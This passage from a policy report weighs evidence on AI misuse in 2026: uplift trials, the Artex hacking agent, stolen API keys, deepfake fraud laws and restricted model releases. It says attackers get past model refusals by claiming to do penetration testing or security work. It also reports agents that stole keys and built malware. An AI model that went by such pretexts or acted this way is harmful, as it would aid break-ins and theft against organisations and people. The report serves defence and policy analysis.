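All these experiments use a safer task as a stand-in for the crime. Hong's volunteers had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to buy materials, set up equipment or hide from the police. A real attacker without those advantages would succeed less often, but GovAI says it is still unknown whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the effect of AI. They might underestimate it, for example, if a model is more useful for choosing equipment than for handling cells.

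Volunteers are also less motivated than criminals. They stop after four hours, and few would spend a week trying to get round a refusal. Trial results are also averages, which matter much less for rare, catastrophic attacks than what the best few people can do, since a criminal group can give the work to its most skilled member.

Decisions about what to publish also bias the evidence, probably toward understating what unprotected models can do, though nobody outside the companies can tell by how much. A company that found a large uplift would have good reason to fix the model before publishing and to withhold details that would show attackers where to look. Gupta and colleagues published their radiological finding, but only after Amazon had dealt with it.

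### What limited harm in each experiment

The evidence favours a different position for each kind of harm. In Hong's laboratory, almost nobody finished, even though the classifiers were off and the models contained a great deal of knowledge. The main obstacle was therefore practical skill, which supports defences outside the model, such as controls on materials and equipment. The result supports restrictions on capability only if better models can help people overcome that obstacle, and none of these trials tested that with the newest models.

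The evidence that capability is the main limit is much stronger for hacking. The tasks that models can complete are growing quickly, open-weight models are only months behind closed ones, and the removal at Moonshot offset only part of one quarter's progress. Better refusals in closed models would do little to stop an attacker who can download Kimi. The main caveat is that these tests mostly use simulated networks, and good defences may hold for longer in practice.

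The case for refusals is strongest when the closed model is much more capable than anything an attacker could download. Amazon's retest and AISI's 40-fold increase both suggest that developers can make a capable model much harder to misuse when they try. But both results depend on a capable model already existing, so a supporter of restrictions can cite them as evidence of how heavily preventing misuse now depends on safeguards that experts still defeat.

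A trial with five groups could separate the effects of capability and safeguards better than any of these studies. Researchers would give volunteers either last year's model or the newest one, each with and without its safeguards, and add an internet-only group as a baseline. Suppose the older model scored 30 without safeguards and 25 with them, and the newer one scored 60 and 28. Greater capability would have doubled the potential for harm, while safeguards kept the actual harm almost level. If the newer model scored 55 with its safeguards on, the case for slowing capability would be much stronger. Skilled testers should take part alongside novices, because a trial with only novices could produce the low score even if skilled users could get past the safeguards.

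## Reports of actual misuse and of restricted releases

Experiments measure what people could do with a model under safe conditions, while evidence of actual criminal use comes from police, security agencies and AI companies. In autumn 2026, much of that evidence concerned a hacking tool called Artex.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Artex is free software that connects a language model to hacking tools so the model can run an attack from the first scan to the theft of data. A Chinese engineer published it in August 2026 on the code-sharing site GitHub. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (Greig, 2026) reports a November 13 FBI warning that criminals and governments were using the tool. Some had gone from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours.

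The FBI's examples included the theft of data on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another case, attackers compromised customers of a cloud backup service and through them reached more than 2,250 other organisations (The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*). On December 5, the FBI issued a public warning about similar campaigns against critical infrastructure, government and law enforcement. American officials suspect that hackers linked to China used Artex in recent break-ins at several agencies, including one into an unclassified CIA system, though China denies involvement (Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*).

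Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described the same pattern in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, a November 24 post. It had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September and attributed this to freely available hacking frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that the agency had not seen attackers exploit new kinds of weakness and thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

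The two agencies seem to differ on how much the tools help. The NCSC said they offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, while the FBI said they let people with minimal expertise run complex operations. Both can be right, because an experienced gang gains mostly speed and lower costs, but a beginner gains access to methods the gang already had.

The most striking figures are from Japan, where the privacy regulator received fewer than 200 reports of data breaches a month from April to June, then 830 in the first 16 days of October, roughly eight times the spring's daily rate, according to *Double Trouble*. But the regulator counts reports from companies, and one break-in at a cloud provider can produce hundreds of them, as the backup-service case shows. The link to AI is also inferred from the timing and the methods, so the figures are weak evidence of how much of the change AI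 caused, though they are good evidence that something changed in October.

### Which models the attackers used

Artex doesn't come with a model, so its users choose one. The FBI examined copies of the tool that attackers controlled and found mostly Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family. It said these models are popular because they are capable enough, they are cheap, and they have no observable safeguards when the user describes the job as penetration testing (an authorised attack that checks a client's security).

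The Flash models are DeepSeek's cheaper line. If attackers prefer them to stronger models such as DeepSeek V4-Pro, model capability isn't limiting these attacks, and slowing the next frontier model would have done little to stop them. American licensing wouldn't have covered DeepSeek, and even a worldwide cap on new training would have left the existing models in use.

Slower progress in earlier years might have helped, because the cheap models are partly derived from expensive ones. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and three other Chinese companies of copying abilities from American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), concludes that this greatly shortened the companies' development time.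 If so, the benefit of slowing frontier development arrives a year or more later and is hard to attribute to the restriction.

DeepSeek could presumably block some of these users itself, because Artex can send its requests to outside providers, and a company that hosts a model can check those requests for signs of hacking. Blocked users could move to another host or run the downloaded weights, but that would take some money and effort, and nobody has reported how many would give up.

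Other attackers used closed models that someone else was paying for. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign that Amazon observed from October 3 to November 5. Artex agents searched the internet for badly secured AI applications and stole their API keys, the passwords that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. The agents checked that each key worked and added it to a shared pool, which they used to fund the search for more keys.

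Identity checks would not have stopped this, because the keys belonged to real customers who had already been verified. Spending limits and alerts about unusual use would have been more useful. Amazon also found a campaign that used live deepfakes to get past the identity checks of cryptocurrency exchanges. The same method could fool an AI company that relies on video calls to verify customers.

Safeguards on closed models also failed in some cases. In November 2026, the security company JFrog found that an Artex agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had uploaded a password-stealing program, disguised as a language model, to Hugging Face. By testing the program on its own machine, the agent published its operator's keys, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 uploads the same day, and JFrog found no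 sign of a real victim.

A year earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that a suspected Chinese state group had used Claude against about 30 targets and succeeded in a few cases (Bloomberg Government's *Why Are Cyberattacks on the Rise?* (2026)). The hackers had told Claude that they worked for a security firm, and Artex users now tell DeepSeek's models much the same story. Criminals can easily get round a refusal that depends on the user's stated purpose, because their requests are nearly identical to those of defenders.

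Artex's developer took the original code off GitHub in October after reports of abuse, but the FBI found that the tool kept spreading through copies, modified versions and a commercial edition.

### What each observer can see

Anthropic's report on its first year of threat intelligence covered 832 banned accounts and found signs that AI lets unskilled attackers work at the level of much more capable ones. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* points out that sophisticated attackers may use open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so its report probably understates what the most capable attackers do.

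This bias can reverse the reported trend. Suppose 1,000 criminals use AI, 80% of them use one company's model, and the company catches half of those. It bans 400 accounts. The next year there are 3,000 criminals, but only 20% use that company's model. The company again catches half, so it bans 300 accounts. It would report 25% fewer bans in a year when the number of criminals tripled. Better safeguards could cause this shift, so a company can't tell from a falling number of bans whether it has prevented harm or moved it elsewhere.

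The companies also choose which cases to publish. A dramatic case shows that a company is vigilant and may support the rules it wants, while a case that went unnoticed for months is embarrassing. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that most were adding AI to methods they already used. That matches the NCSC's view a year later, but OpenAI would not have seen anyone who had switched to DeepSeek.

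Google can also detect misuse of other companies' models because it sells security services and investigates break-ins for clients. In November 2025 it described malware from Russian military hackers that got its commands from Qwen, an open-weight Alibaba model, through Hugging Face. Google would not have found this malware by monitoring its own chatbot.

Evidence from outside the AI companies has other gaps. A victim can usually see that an attack was fast and automated, but not which model ran it. Amazon learned about the stolen keys because the agents sent requests containing their working notes to decoy servers, so its evidence comes from attackers careless enough to be fooled. The FBI's ranking of models likewise covers only Artex users whose systems it could examine.

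Counts of the tools themselves are worse evidence of misuse. The security company Infrawatch found 8,105 computers running Artex and similar frameworks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The frameworks began as legitimate testing tools, and some of those computers presumably belong to security staff doing their jobs.

The British, American and Amazon findings have different biases, but all indicate that many attackers use cheap open models or access that isn't their own. This conclusion is therefore fairly secure for hacking in late 2026, but the findings provide little evidence about espionage groups that avoid notice.

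### How much ordinary security would have stopped

The NCSC lists mundane weaknesses that attackers exploit: leaked or default passwords, unprotected connections between programs, and badly configured servers. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports, citing the agency's annual review, that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts. This doesn't show that 88% were preventable, since an attack on a public-facing application can use a flaw that nobody knew about. The figure covers the year to August 2026, just before the rise that the NCSC described in November.

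Many organisations leave known weaknesses open, partly because few skilled attackers used to look for them. Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems argues in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) that skilled attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, so an obscure company faced only crude automated scans. AI agents are cheap enough to search everyone's systems for old servers and forgotten passwords. A weakness that was a tolerable risk in 2024 may therefore be urgent now, although neither the weakness nor the remedy has changed.

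Speed is harder to deal with because, as Roth points out, an alert can arrive in seconds, while the decision to take an important system offline may take an hour. The FBI wants organisations to contain attacks automatically and to require a person's approval for payments (Constantin, 2026, *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'*). Today's attackers also generate a lot of detectable activity. The NCSC recommends planting fake passwords and decoy systems, which a fast-moving agent is likely to access, but warns that later tools may be stealthier.

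"Preventable" incidents also take time and money to prevent. A bank can do everything on the NCSC's list, but a dental practice with one part-time technician probably can't.

Ordinary security may also stop being enough. In December 2026, AISI published results for its hardest simulated network, which has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and the NCSC cautioned that the test did not prove that AI could evade a capable security team. Still, this threat differs from the one in the autumn's reports, because a model this capable without safeguards could break into some organisations that had followed the advice.

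### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

Models far weaker than frontier models are enough for fraud and sexual deepfakes. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues. The models that made this possible are now old, and a ban on training above 10²⁵ operations would not affect them.

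If a second person had called the finance director back on a known number, the call would probably have stopped the transfer. The FBI now recommends this kind of payment check. AI can also help potential victims. OpenAI estimated in its October 2025 report that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it for scams. This ratio has the same bias as the bans because it leaves out scammers who use downloaded models.

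Laws against particular uses work best when authorities can reach the offender or an intermediary. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that used an AI clone of President Biden's voice to tell them not to vote in the primary. The next month, the Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing limits on artificial voices in automated calls cover AI clones. It later fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, and a phone company that had carried them paid $1 million. The consultant was an identifiable American. An anonymous fraud ring abroad is harder to punish directly, but it still needs phone companies and banks, so lawmakers can act against it indirectly by imposing duties on those businesses.

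The main American law on sexual deepfakes is the Take It Down Act, which took effect in May 2025. The law makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Since May 19, 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim.

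The removal duty was therefore not yet in force during the Grok scandal of the previous winter. It would have helped victims whose images appeared publicly on X, though the images could have spread a long way in 48 hours and each victim would first have had to find them. It wouldn't have stopped Grok from making images in private chats, because the Act covers publishing an image or threatening to publish one, but not making one. If Grok had been trained to refuse these requests, the refusal would have applied to both public and private images. Nobody can add a refusal to a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded, but the law applies to that person as soon as they publish an image.

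Authorities can also sue the businesses that sell the service. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of popular "nudify" websites in August 2024, and by mid-2025 ten such sites were offline or unreachable from California. New sites can replace them, but a site that has to keep changing its address is harder for a teenager to find, and much of this abuse comes from classmates and former partners rather than professional criminals.

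These results show that the laws can be used to punish offenders and remove images, but not that fewer people make deepfakes. Platforms could help by publishing how many removal requests they receive, how long removal takes and how often the same image reappears.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but did not sell it to the public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The first partners to get access included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. About 40 other organisations that maintain important software got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. The White House later asked the company not to widen access.

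Large firms gained from this, though mostly outside the market for AI models. Microsoft and Apple could look for flaws in their own products before attackers had a comparable tool, and anyone who installs the resulting updates benefits, including small companies. CrowdStrike's smaller competitors had to sell security services without access to the tool. This safety measure therefore favoured large firms, and no law required it. OpenAI similarly provides GPT-5.5 Cyber, a specialist model, to selected organisations, including British banks (ICAEW's *The AI cyber wars are hotting up*).

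Selective access could be made fairer without opening it to everyone. Anthropic could admit any security firm that passes the same published check, or let an independent body choose the firms. OpenAI's Daybreak programme spreads the benefit differently, by helping find and fix flaws in open-source software, which companies of every size use.

How much time defenders gained depends on how soon attackers could get the same ability elsewhere. Lawfare argued in June that open-weight models had already made the question largely moot. Its example was Moonshot's Kimi 2.5, which came out in late January 2026, about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and six weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.2. An independent evaluation found Kimi competitive with both on structured security tasks but weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, the ability that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos. The example is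 therefore poor support for Lawfare's conclusion.

Later comparisons suggest a longer lag. Kimi K3 arrived in July, three months after Mythos Preview, and still fell well short of the leading American models in the two governments' simulated attack. If AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag for other open-weight models is right, a downloadable equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November. In June, AISI expected open models to reach similar abilities soon, according to MLex's *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, may have closed much of the gap even after Moonshot removed hacking material from its training. However, Moonshot's test can't be compared directly with AISI's.

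Defenders therefore had perhaps four to seven months. A week after the announcement, British ministers wrote to businesses that attackers would target ordinary companies of every size, and urged them to fix outdated software and weak passwords (Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*). In November the NCSC was still finding forgotten keys and unprotected connections. The extra time probably helped software makers with access to Mythos more than the many organisations that had only the letter, because the software makers could fix flaws for all their customers.

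The autumn attacks also differed from the threat the restriction addressed. Mythos finds unknown flaws in software, while most Artex users needed only a leaked password. Withholding Mythos could not have prevented those attacks, but that doesn't show the restriction was useless, since without it some attackers might have had both Mythos and Artex.

### The curb on foreign access to Fable 5

In June 2026, the Commerce Department temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models, including Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' citizenship, so Americans lost access too. Defenders, who unlike the Mythos partners had no protected access, also lost Fable 5.

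Contrary to the entrenchment claim, the curbs did the most harm to one of the largest AI developers and could only help its competitors. If such curbs became permanent, though, every developer would need a system for verifying citizenship, and OpenAI could pay for one much more easily than a start-up could.

The order was a poor way to keep determined foreign users from the models. According to NSA, CISA and FBI, Chinese AI companies already get around American developers' geographic limits through a grey market of resellers known as transfer stations. These users would have kept looking for ways to use the models, while an ordinary hospital in Germany would have obeyed the order. Kimi K3 came out the next month, which gave foreign customers a strong model that no American order could switch off.

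### Anthropic's pause on new releases

Anthropic's November pause on general releases of new frontier models leaves its existing models on sale, so customers miss only the improvements the new models would have brought. OpenAI and Google can still sell their own new models. Unlike the Mythos programme, the pause gives no announced advantage to a group of large partners.

It is too early to measure any benefit to defenders, but the pause alone can't keep advanced hacking ability scarce. AISI's results show that OpenAI's Astra models have this ability when their safeguards are off, and customers can already use GPT-6.2 Astra with the safeguards on. If open-weight developers stay four to seven months behind, a downloadable model with similar abilities should appear in the first half of 2027. By pausing alone, Anthropic can only avoid being the easiest source of hacking help until then. A pause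 by every leading developer would do more, partly because Chinese companies would have no newer model to copy.

### Which restrictions reach which misuse

The table uses this evidence to rate how a restriction would affect six kinds of misuse. "Prevents" means it would probably stop many cases, "delays" means it would hold attackers up until they find a substitute, and "misses" means it would have little effect. The ratings are judgements, and those for biological weapons rest on the experiments because the reports of misuse contain no comparable attack.

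| Misuse | Licences or caps for frontier training | Limited release | Refusals and account bans | Laws against the use | Defences at the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins using models anyone can already download | Misses | Misses | Misses | Misses most attackers abroad | Prevents |
| Break-ins using stolen or resold access to closed models | Misses | Delays, for withheld models only | Prevents some | Misses most attackers abroad | Prevents |
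| Break-ins that need the newest models | Delays | Delays | Delays | Misses most attackers abroad | Prevents some |
| Fraud with cloned voices or faces | Misses | Misses | Misses professionals | Prevents some, through banks and phone companies | Prevents, through payment checks |
| Sexual deepfakes | Misses | Misses | Prevents in popular apps | Prevents some publication | Prevents some reposting |
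| Help with biological weapons | Delays | Delays | Prevents for most novices, until open models catch up | Misses determined attackers | Prevents some, through controls on materials |
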